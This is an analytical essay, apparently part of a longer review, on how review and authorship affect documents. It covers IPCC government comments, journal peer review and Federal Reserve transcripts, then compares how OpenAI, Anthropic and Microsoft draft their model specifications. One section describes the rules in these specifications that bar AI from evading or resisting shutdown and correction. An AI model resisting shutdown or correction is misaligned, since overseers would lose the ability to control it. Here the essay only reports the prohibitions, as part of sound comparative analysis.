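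Three of the study's four authors had edited the report that this summary belongs to, including Katharine Mach, who assigned the purposes. They knew why people had made each change, which an outsider would have had to guess. But they were judging their own and their colleagues' work, and might have recorded a political concession as an improvement in clarity. The fourth author, who hadn't edited the report, checked the coding, which helps somewhat. The summary also wasn't one of the two with especially tense plenaries, where the pattern could have been different.

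### Which governments comment, and on what

The written comments show what governments want before they start bargaining. For the 2022 summary on ways to cut emissions, governments sent 4,954 comments on a 43-page draft, or about 115 a page. The scientists lengthened the text from 17,359 words to 22,212 in response.

Bayer and Crippa matched these comments to 40 passages of the draft and found that countries with more oil wealth per person commented more. Their simplest model predicts about three comments per passage from a country with almost no oil, such as Spain, nearly five from Denmark, and almost 13 from Saudi Arabia. The Saudi figure is probably too high, since Saudi Arabia made 202 comments, or about five per passage, in a somewhat smaller set of the same comments.

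Governments also commented more on passages that affected their own economies. A country whose industrial output was one standard deviation above the average was about 40 percentage points more likely to comment on passages about carbon capture, which stores carbon dioxide underground instead of releasing it. Countries with large farm sectors were similarly more likely to comment on passages about land use. Small island states also seemed to take more interest in carbon capture, but that estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

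These governments wanted different changes. One draft passage recommended carbon capture in industry "for remaining CO2", meaning CO2 left after other measures. Norway, an oil producer, asked the scientists to delete those words, which would have removed a limit on when to use the technology. Saint Lucia, a small island state, asked for a note about the technology's drawbacks. Each request served the government's interests, but one would have removed a hedge from the sentence and the other would have added one, so the number of hedges in the final text could have stayed the same even if both had succeeded.

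Conflicts like this may leave the writers with more freedom. Bayer and Crippa report in a conference abstract, *Governments as Reviewers in International Cooperation*, that the scientists kept more discretion over a sentence when governments asked for opposing changes than when governments wanted the same thing. If that's right, ten reviewers who disagree could influence a sentence less than three who agree.

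### Whose comments get in

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, also examined which comments the scientists accepted. Their sample was 3,646 of the comments on the 2022 summary, excluding grammar corrections and comments that made several points. Research assistants compared the text before and after, and counted a comment as accepted if the scientists had changed anything in response. The scientists accepted 31% of the comments by this generous standard, and deleted something, sometimes just a word, in response to 8%.

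Some accepted comments made the text more precise. For example, the draft explained in general terms why wind and solar power supply a smaller share of electricity than of generating capacity. The United States asked why solar supplied only half as much electricity as wind when both had about the same capacity. The scientists replaced a sentence containing "generally" with one saying that wind produces about twice as much electricity as the same capacity of solar.

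Crippa and Bayer tested whether scientists favoured their own governments. Each passage in the summary cites the chapters it draws on, so they could identify the people responsible for it and calculate what share of them worked in the commenting country. They then compared comments on the same passage, adjusting for how well each country does across all passages.

A government's comments were more likely to be accepted when more of the scientists responsible for the passage were academics from its country. The predicted chance of acceptance was 43% with no such academics and 63% when they made up about a third of the team. Both figures are well above the overall acceptance rate of 31%, so the difference between them is more informative than the figures themselves. A third is also an unusually high share. In a more ordinary case, British academics made up 12% of the team behind a passage on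 energy demand, which raised the British government's chances by about nine percentage points.

Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments pressure their scientists, because they found no clear favouritism among authors who weren't researchers, a group that includes ministry staff. But this finding doesn't rule out pressure. Each extra percentage point of academics from the same country raised the chance of acceptance by about 0.7 points, and the estimate for non-researchers was 0.5, with more uncertainty.

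Their own explanation is that academics have career reasons to help governments, which appoint people to commissions and set priorities for research funding. They invited 1,201 IPCC authors to take a survey, and 225 replied. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that IPCC reports influence national research strategies and funding, and 60% had joined partly to become more visible in their field. About half had faced a conflict between protecting the report's integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. These answers make the career explanation plausible, but they don't show that anyone accepted a comment for that reason.

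The explanation could also be innocent, because a country with strong research on, say, steel may both send better comments about steel and supply many of that chapter's authors. Comparing comments on the same passage doesn't rule this out, and neither does adjusting for how often a country's comments succeed overall, because the advantage is specific to one country on one subject.

### An experiment that didn't find the effect

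An experiment can get around this problem by attaching different countries to the same comment. In an experiment within their survey, Crippa and Bayer showed IPCC authors six invented report sentences, each with an invented government comment, and asked whether they would change the text. They attributed about half of the comments to the IPCC author's own country and the rest to another country chosen at random.

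The 167 authors who took part made 966 decisions. They accepted about 54% of the comments from other countries. The rate was roughly five percentage points lower for comments from their own country, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was significant only among non-researchers, who were almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, but there were just 19 people in this group.

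Crippa and Bayer offer two reasons why the experiment might have missed a real bias. First, IPCC authors normally check a comment against a report of more than a thousand pages, which can give them a respectable reason to accept it, and the survey had no such report. Second, IPCC authors normally decide in teams, so nobody can tell who gave way. Survey respondents decided alone, so they may have been especially careful not to look partisan, and ministry staff may have overcorrected.

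This could be true, but the researchers acknowledge that they thought of it after seeing the results. They also estimate that they would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect of the size they found. So the experiment is too small to rule out bias, and it doesn't confirm it either. I put more weight on the innocent explanation than they do, because the favouritism appeared only where the quality of the comments could vary.

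All six invented comments in the experiment were requests to soften or qualify the text, such as by replacing "high confidence" with "medium-to-high confidence" or adding "depending on regional and institutional contexts". Authors accepted about half of them. Scientists seem fairly willing to qualify a sentence when someone asks, at least in a survey where their answers have no consequences.

### What journal reviewers change

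Scientific journal reviewers are a useful comparison because they usually have less at stake in a sentence than a government does. In *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) compared the submitted and published versions of 446 medical trial reports. They used software to find sentences in the discussion sections that mentioned a limitation of the study, and to count hedges from a list of 190 words and phrases weighted by strength.

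Hedging barely changed, rising from 2.06 to 2.13 hedges per 100 words, which is less than one extra hedge in a 1,000-word discussion. The average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87 per paper. Of the 202 manuscripts that initially had none, 63 had at least one when published.

The small change in average hedging may hide larger changes in both directions. The researchers read the reviews of the two papers whose scores had changed the most and found requests both to tone down claims and to be less speculative. If reviewers prompt softer wording for strong claims and firmer wording for tentative ones, the average can stay the same even though the paper has improved.

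Counting hedges also misses a lot of uncertainty. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain it was. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses doubt without using any of the listed hedges. A reviewer who gets an author to add that sentence has made the paper more cautious without raising its hedge count. The limitation sentences are probably a better measure.

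Most studies of preprints (papers posted online before journal review) look at conclusions rather than hedges. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprint abstracts with their published versions. A main conclusion clearly changed in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. More than half had only minor changes, and most of those neither strengthened nor softened the claim.

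Studies of clinical research found even fewer changes to the main message. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found that 65 of 119 trial reports differed in some way between preprint and journal article, but only two changed their main conclusion. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* found that the preprint and the journal article had consistent interpretations in 96.2% of pairs. However, *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* cites one study that found significant changes to results and conclusions in 55% of 66 pairs, and another that found only marginal changes in 67 pairs.

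All of these comparisons leave out papers that never appeared in a journal, so they don't measure rejection, which is a journal's strongest power. If reviewers rejected the papers with the most extreme claims, the comparisons would understate the effect of review.

Journal review seems to add technical detail. *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* (Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues, 2022) examined 27,467 manuscripts submitted to four Royal Society journals and found that their statistical content increased during review, even in manuscripts that already had a lot of it. The added statistics give readers more to check a claim against, though they don't necessarily make the claim more precise.

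### Reviewers who can't reject the text

Reviewers can make a text more careful even when they can't reject it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of medical research, has to publish a final report on every project it pays for, so its reviewers can't reject a report, although its editors can keep sending one back. Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, looked at 64 of these reports for comments about "spin", which means presenting results in a misleadingly favourable way.

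Reviewers or editors found spin in 55 of the 64 reports. The authors dealt with the comments in 47 of those cases, 38 times by changing the report and nine times by giving a good reason not to. Most reports needed only one or two revisions, and none needed more than four. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues checked only whether the authors had responded to what reviewers noticed, not whether the final reports were free of spin.

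The improvement didn't extend to journal articles about the same results, 61% of which contained the same spin that the funder's reviewers had found. The share was similar whether journals accepted the articles after the authors had seen the comments (58%) or before (63%). So the authors seem to have changed the report because an editor was waiting for it, not because the comments had changed how they described their work.

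### What different reviewers add

Nearly all of these reviewers made texts longer, perhaps because it's easier to ask for an extra sentence than to persuade someone to give one up. They differed more in what the extra words did:

- Technical experts tend to add precision, such as statistics and clearer explanations. Governments can do this too when they know the subject, as the American question about wind and solar shows.
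- Reviewers whose job is to catch overstatement add qualification. It often comes as a sentence about what a study can't show, and less often as a "may" in front of the main claim.
- Reviewers with a stake in the outcome add examples that suit them and contest the emphasis. If they can also block the text, the result is sometimes silence, as with the figures that grouped countries by income.

None of this evidence comes from AI documents, but the differences between reviewers probably matter there too. An outside researcher who comments on a safety framework is like a journal reviewer, and might ask the company to define a test or admit what it can't detect. A product team that would have to delay a release is more like an oil-producing country at the IPCC. If the team's approval is required, we should look for missing commitments as well as hedged ones.

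AI companies rarely publish their drafts, so researchers can seldom check what changes during review. They can, however, compare the successive public drafts of the European Union's code of practice for AI models to see what changed between rounds.

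## Do people write differently when their name is on the text?

When a team revises a text, as IPCC authors do, outsiders usually can't tell who softened a sentence. A signature removes that anonymity, which could make an author bolder or more cautious. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. After members of its rate-setting committee unexpectedly learned that the public would read their transcripts, they seem to have prepared more and challenged the chair less.

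### What a single author has

A person who writes and signs a text alone usually has sole control of the wording, takes the public credit or blame, and doesn't need to satisfy colleagues who object. These three conditions don't always occur together. A speechwriter may choose every word of a speech that a politician gets the credit for. A Supreme Court justice signs a majority opinion that clerks may have drafted and other justices have commented on.

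| Text | Who controls the wording | Whose name the public sees | Can colleagues block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court majority opinion | One justice, who may have to accept changes | The author's and those of the justices who join | Yes, by refusing to join |
| Supreme Court dissent by one justice | That justice | That justice's | No |
| Remark at a Federal Reserve meeting before November 1993 | The speaker | Nobody's, as most speakers believed | No, but they can argue back |
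| The same kind of remark afterwards | The speaker | The speaker's, five years later | No, but they can argue back |

A signature can't explain why justices write clearer dissents than majority opinions, since both carry the author's name. Freedom from colleagues might.

In the Federal Reserve case, publicity changed, but the speakers still controlled their words and faced the same colleagues. These three factors are rarely so easy to separate in AI documents. For example, Claude's constitution has two named lead authors, but readers can't tell who wrote which sentence.

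### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. It has 19 members when every seat is filled: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All of them speak at its meetings, but only twelve vote at any one time.

Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed no tapes or transcripts were kept afterwards. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later agreed to publish future ones too, with a five-year delay. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

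Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this as a natural experiment. Using records of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, they found that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals less often after the discovery, when they knew that outsiders would read their words.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give the raw counts for voting members, leaving out 1993. Each period covers 32 meetings.

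| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements voiced in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| Of these, by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Formal votes against the proposal | 35 | 13 |
| Of these, by governors | 16 | 2 |

Voiced disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Formal dissents fell even more steeply, although the committee was already publishing its votes before 1993. Members who had kept quiet in the discussion may have felt less able to vote against the proposal afterwards. If not, something besides the transcripts must have made the committee more agreeable.

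Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, suggest two possible reasons for the drop in disagreement: new members were more moderate, and Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement. They also point out that disagreement was already low, so the drop was small. Their own study of every transcript from 1978 to 2007 found that leadership affected deliberation more than transparency did.

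Members may also have moved their arguments into private discussions, so the transcripts could show less disagreement even if members argued just as much. Greenspan predicted that publication would encourage private one-on-one discussions before the meetings. Swank and colleagues quote the former governor Laurence Meyer, who said that Greenspan visited the governors beforehand and later used a Monday board meeting to share his views. Meyer called the Monday discussions a "much truer give-and-take" than the formal meeting the next day. The regional presidents didn't attend the Monday discussions, and their voiced disagreements fell from 31 to 22, a much smaller drop than the governors'.

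### Pressure that doesn't come from the public

Members also held back for reasons unrelated to transcripts. Meade (2005) found in *The FOMC* that, by her corrected figures for 1989 to 1997, voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. She suggests members may have voted against him only when the disagreement was large enough. They might have worried that frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or wanted to support the chair, who had to defend the decision in Congress.

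Members without a vote voiced disagreement more often than voting members, 19.3% of the time. All the governors vote, so the non-voters were all regional presidents, who tend to disagree more anyway. The difference could come from that, or from having a vote making people more careful.

At the Bank of England, where the public also learns how each member voted, dissents averaged 17% of votes over several years from mid-1998. Attaching names to votes publicly evidently doesn't lead to the same amount of conformity everywhere. A committee's customs and its chair's power probably matter too.

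### More preparation, but fewer challenges

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, examined what members talked about, because counting disagreements can't show whether people prepared better. They treated the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the outlook discussion, members presented views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the policy debate, Greenspan spoke first and the others had to respond to his proposal.

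After publication became likely, members used about 30% more words in the policy debate but asked 29% fewer questions. They also quoted more numbers in both parts. The prospect of publication may not explain all of these differences, because the economy also changed and the staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions.

To get around this, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations, since outsiders know less about their ability. The statistical model was:

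speech measure = member's usual level + meeting's level + η × experience + φ × experience after publication

Experience is the number of years a member has worked in the Federal Reserve system, and the last term is zero before November 1993. A negative φ means that the measured quantity increased more for newcomers than for veterans. For the count of numbers quoted in the outlook discussion, φ was −0.21, so a newcomer's count rose by about 4.2 more than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. That difference is roughly half the earlier average count.

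The table gives these newcomer effects as percentages of the average before publication.

| | Outlook discussion | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements made | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Overlap with colleagues' topics | 7% less | 5.5% more |
| Estimated chance of not voicing dissent | Not measured | 3.5% higher |

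Newcomers seem to have brought more evidence and new topics to the prepared discussion, then kept closer to their colleagues when they had to react to Greenspan. The private board meetings probably don't explain this, because the results were stronger among regional presidents alone.

The evidence of conformity is weaker than it appears in the last row of the table. Hansen and colleagues used the topics a member discussed to estimate that member's chance of dissenting. When they instead used the disagreements Meade had recorded by reading the transcripts, the newcomer effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

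The evidence of preparation also has a problem. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found an effect of similar size on the use of numbers in the outlook discussion, although it was uncertain enough to be noise. The fall in newcomers' questions and statements is more convincing because no similar fall appeared in the check.

Hansen and colleagues think preparation did at least as much good as conformity did harm, because the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues and Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. They interpret this as influence, but newcomers might also have got better at guessing what Greenspan would talk about.

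### When having to justify oneself helps

Psychologists study a broader version of this question under the name accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model in which people respond in one of three ways:

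- If they know what the audience thinks and haven't committed themselves, they take the easy option and move towards the audience's view.
- If they don't know what the audience thinks and haven't committed themselves, they consider more sides of the question and look for flaws in their own reasoning.
- If they have already committed themselves, they look for reasons why they were right.

*Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) reviews the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability is most likely to reduce bias if people learn about it before they form an opinion, and if they expect questions from a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. Most kinds of accountability don't meet all these conditions.

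The Federal Reserve results fit this fairly well. Members prepared their remarks for the outlook discussion with future readers in mind, and could only guess at those readers' opinions. By the policy debate, they knew what Greenspan wanted. He had always heard their objections, but now everyone else would eventually learn who had challenged him.

Even experienced professionals may aim for what their audience will accept. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could make them emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

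For someone drafting an AI value document, when their name is attached may matter as much as whether it is. An author who knows from the beginning that outside experts will ask for reasons might think harder about a rule. If the company adds the author's name only after the rule is finished, the author has more reason to defend it than to look for mistakes.

### Signed and unsigned judgments

Some court opinions carry a judge's name and others carry only the court's. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of a name on the writing, because courts don't decide at random which opinions to sign. Some US appeals courts have staff attorneys write many of their unpublished opinions, which often appear without a judge's name. If those opinions are plainer, it may be because the cases are easier.

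The EU Court of Justice allows a closer comparison. In many of its cases an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, publishes a signed opinion proposing how the judges should decide. The judges then deliberate in secret and issue one collective judgment, with no published dissents. Both texts address the same facts and legal questions, so a researcher could score each for vagueness and compare them.

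Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the name. The Advocate General also decides the wording alone, whereas the judges have to agree on a text. And only the judgment decides the case, so an Advocate General can explore arguments that the judges have good reason to leave out. Counting how often the judges follow the Advocate General wouldn't help, because that measures agreement on the result rather than differences in wording.

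Court records show that judges can disagree more in private than in public. Meade cites research on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conference votes but 9% in the published decisions. Some justices may have changed their minds after the conference, and others may have wanted the Court to look united. These figures measure votes, so they can't show whether the justices who signed opinions wrote more cautiously.

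### Bolder or more cautious?

Named authors might write more boldly, because they get the credit for a clear or original position and can't hide behind a group. Or they might hedge more, because readers will know who made any mistakes.

Economic theory allows for both conformity and boldness in signed texts. Hansen and colleagues explain that people who are unsure of their own ability tend to stay with the group to avoid being the only one who was wrong. People who know how able they are may instead exaggerate their differences from the group. Some of them may know they are poorly informed and take a surprising position to look clever, so a bold signed text isn't necessarily well informed.

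The newcomers at the Federal Reserve are one example of caution among people who still have a reputation to build. Hansen and colleagues also cite research in which inexperienced stock analysts kept their forecasts closer to the consensus than experienced ones did.

The evidence for boldness is less direct, and the effect depends on whom the speaker wants to impress. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) studied 5,570 recommendations from 347 Federal Reserve meetings between 1970 and 2008. After the 1993 change, disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among regional presidents.

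After 1993, the presidents also responded more to unemployment in their own regions. They usually wanted higher interest rates than the chair did, but they moved towards lower rates when local unemployment was high. The predicted chance that a typical president would disagree with the chair was 29% when regional unemployment was about three points below the national rate, the lowest in the data, and roughly zero when it was about three points above, the highest. There was no clear pattern of this kind before 1993. Publicity may have made the presidents more willing to speak for people in their regions, even when this meant disagreeing with the chair.

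Iaryczower and colleagues also estimate that publicity improved the members' recommendations overall, although it made them better in recessions and worse in booms. They suggest that members suppressed their usual preferences for high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. Nobody can observe the correct interest rate directly, so this result depends heavily on their model of the economy and of what members want.

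None of the Federal Reserve researchers measured hedging or vagueness in a written text. A member can disagree with the chair in guarded words or agree with him in precise ones, so the results are better evidence of which positions people take in public than of how they word them.

If the pattern carries over to AI companies, a junior employee who signs a safety rule might stay close to what the company's leaders are known to want. A well-established researcher might be more willing to write something the leaders dislike, especially one who cares more about what outside experts think. A company could test the effect of signing by asking employees to draft the same rule alone, after telling a random half that it would publish their names.

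## How do OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft write their model specifications, and does it show?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft drafted their model specifications in different ways, so comparing the texts gives a rough test of whether procedure matters. OpenAI's Model Spec, which has dozens of contributors, relies more on explicit rules than Claude's constitution, which has two lead authors and relies more on the model's judgment. This mostly contradicts the simplest prediction, that a text with more contributors will be vaguer. But the constitution is more explicit on some questions, and the companies differ in so many other ways that procedure may explain little of the difference between the texts.

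### How each company drafts

Researchers, lawyers, communications staff and product teams at OpenAI all comment on the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. One of their drafting principles is that the Spec "should sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

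Much of the Spec's precision comes from worked examples. Most of them pair a request with one response that follows the Spec and one that breaks it, and the writers prefer borderline requests. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response supplies the plan, and the bad one starts with ethical questions about tobacco. Two employees could both accept the principle of assuming the best about users and still disagree about this request, so they have to settle the disagreement to write the example.

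OpenAI considers a rule good if one person can take a realistic request and write an answer that another person recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, though it accepts that some cases at the margins will require judgment. This standard resembles the test of vagueness based on how often readers agree.

This is OpenAI's own description of its procedure, and it has an interest in making the procedure look good. If consensus is only "often" possible, somebody must decide the remaining cases, and a department that can block a change has more influence than one that others can overrule. The number of contributors may also overstate how much bargaining goes on, because OpenAI describes much of the writing as "translation", which means putting other teams' existing work on behaviour and safety into simpler, more consistent language.

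Claude's constitution has a smaller core group, made up of two lead authors and three other named people. Claude models also contributed, which is unusual because the text is about them. They might notice passages that a model would misread and a human reviewer would miss. But they cannot block the text, and a model trained on an earlier draft might agree with the ideas only because of that training. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a passage is right.

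Microsoft published its Humanist AI Code of Conduct as a draft on September 14, 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company had worked on it for five to six months, consulted experts, and wanted public feedback over the next six weeks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said some questions were still open, such as how the AI should interact with someone in a sensitive state. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft wants it to guide model development from 2027.

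Microsoft consulted experts, but that doesn't show how many people wrote the draft or who could block a sentence, so it adds little to the comparison between large and small groups. It may be more useful as evidence about review. Six weeks from publication was October 26. Once Microsoft releases a final version, readers can compare it with the draft to see whether the open questions were answered with firm rules or with phrases like "where appropriate".

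### White lies

White lies make a good test case because most people value both honesty and kindness. Suppose a user shares a clumsy poem about a dog that has just died and asks whether the poem is any good.

Anthropic's constitution is strict about white lies. It acknowledges that many people think it's fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but says Claude "should not even tell white lies of this kind". If Claude disliked a user's poem, it would have to find something kind to say that was also true.

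OpenAI says its model should be polite while "stopping short of white lies that could amount to sycophancy" and harm the user's interests. Here OpenAI deals openly with a conflict between the Spec's rules on lying and on warmth, as it set out to do. But the wording is less clear than Anthropic's rule. Readers could take it as a ban on all white lies, with the reason attached, or as a ban on only the harmful ones, which might allow some undeserved praise for a poem.

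OpenAI's rule is also easier to set aside, because truthfulness is a default that users can override. They must do so with an explicit instruction, and the mood of a conversation shouldn't make the model less truthful. Anthropic treats honesty as nearly an absolute rule.

The simple prediction holds for white lies. The text with two lead authors has the clearer and more demanding rule, even though it generally relies on judgment rather than rules. Perhaps each extra reviewer thinks of another case where a flat ban would be unkind. But two lead authors who cared less about honesty could just as easily have written the softer version.

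### Shutdown and consciousness

The three texts are much closer on shutdown. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec lists "evading shutdown" among the aims that OpenAI's models must not adopt. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" their AI systems. According to BNN Bloomberg, Microsoft's draft requires the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown. The AI must also count any breach of the code as a failure, which should make it less willing to take dangerous steps to finish a task.

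Anthropic gives the most explanation. It says why it wants Claude to accept correction at this stage of AI development. It also allows Claude to be a "conscientious objector", which means Claude can refuse to help with something it considers wrong but can't resist by lying, sabotaging the work or preventing its own shutdown. Checking only whether each text has a firm rule would miss this difference.

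Three procedures therefore produced nearly the same rule, which makes sense if the people involved already agreed about it. In the bargaining model, adding members who want the same rule doesn't change the text, and probably few employees at any of these companies would argue that an AI should be free to resist shutdown. Procedure should matter more for questions on which colleagues disagree.

Anthropic and Microsoft disagree about whether AI could be conscious. Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has or could develop some kind of moral status, while Microsoft says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might have rights or deserve welfare. Microsoft's text would look stronger on this point if judged by how few hedges it contains, although scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in an AI system.

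### Why the larger group might write more rules

OpenAI's procedure may encourage explicit rules. OpenAI describes the Spec as a coordination tool that gives different departments a shared vocabulary and a way to propose and review changes. Two authors who work closely together can rely on a common understanding of a phrase like "good judgment", but a lawyer and an engineer who rarely talk may need the text to settle their arguments. This fits the prediction that people who can't count on shared norms will want more of the terms in writing.

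Other reasons for OpenAI's rules have nothing to do with the number of contributors:

- The public can use an explicit rule to tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or what the company intended.
- A model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, so a specific rule makes its answers to similar requests more consistent.
- Some rules compensate for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training without the rule.

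If the last reason is important, the Spec could need fewer rules of this kind as models improve. But OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make the Spec unnecessary. Questions about values may have no single correct answer. And if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide everything else.

The contrast with Anthropic is also a matter of degree. For side effects, OpenAI gives its models a list of factors to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to the goal, without claiming that a mechanical rule could settle every case. As its systems become more autonomous, it expects their reliability to depend increasingly on broader skills, such as expressing uncertainty well. But Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

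### Readers, training and company philosophy

The intended reader explains part of the difference. OpenAI writes for employees and policymakers who want to check what a model should do, and rules are easier to check than reasons. Anthropic writes mainly for Claude, so it can spend many pages on reasons that would bore a human reader. The two companies' uses overlap, though, because OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Spec. Writing for people also doesn't guarantee clear rules, since diplomats write declarations for people and many of those are vague.

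The training method seems less important. In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution made up of short principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 constitution is a long essay, but Anthropic uses it in training in a similar way. This suggests that this kind of training doesn't determine the style, though models may still learn differently from rules than from reasons.

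Company philosophy is probably a better explanation, and the clearest evidence is from Microsoft. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, Suleyman, who heads the division, described the goal as AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", without a high degree of autonomy. If work on the code took five to six months, it started months later, in March or April 2026. In June, while the company was still drafting, eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026) reported that Suleyman had criticized Anthropic for speculating about consciousness in its constitution. The firm passages about human control and consciousness that appeared in September match what he had already said in public. Expert consultation may have changed the details, but it probably didn't produce those positions.

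OpenAI's philosophy also favours explicit instructions. It wants its models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and so needs rules about who can override what. It doesn't want them to pursue the good of humanity as their own goal, because the company would then have to decide moral questions for everyone. Anthropic is more willing to ask Claude to weigh considerations for itself.

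A company's philosophy can also affect its choice of procedure. A company that wants behaviour everyone can check has good reason to invite dozens of people to comment, while one that wants its model to have a coherent character may prefer to have a few people write the specification. Procedure and style would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

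In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment with principles from the public. They asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and let them add their own. The researchers removed duplicates and turned the statements with broad support into principles. They then trained one model on these principles and another on principles that Anthropic's staff had written.

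About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The researchers reported that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics tests. When asked about a contentious subject, the model trained on the public's principles was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse.

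Changing who supplied the principles changed the trained model, at least slightly. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because both models came from the same developer and went through similar training. But it doesn't test the effect of group size, and the researchers edited the statements themselves.

The experiment had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public could not adopt or reject the constitution as a whole.

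### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI tried a different method two years later. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking, without having to read the Model Spec.

OpenAI then asked a reasoning model to rank the same responses according to the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree about 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

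The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the reasoning model on human preference data. The model may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like, rather than because the Spec required those answers. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and also admits that the Spec leaves a lot open, citing the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Different readers could apply that instruction very differently, so a text with many explicit rules can still be vague.

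The researchers turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec, and tested which ones would bring the rankings closer to the public's. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The second method picked up some things the first missed. For example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. However, the second method wouldn't work with a million participants, because one researcher couldn't read all their answers.

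Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording, and others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest because they conflicted with its principles or weren't feasible. It made these decisions in its normal internal reviews, where reviewers considered risks that a participant looking at one conversation had little reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule would let someone target political persuasion at huge numbers of people.

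That's a reasonable concern, but it also shows how little power the participants had. OpenAI chose the requests, decided what the answers implied, and never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. The higher a rule stood in the chain of command, the less likely OpenAI was to accept a change to it. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults, which users can often change themselves, and the least over rules that nobody outside the company can override.

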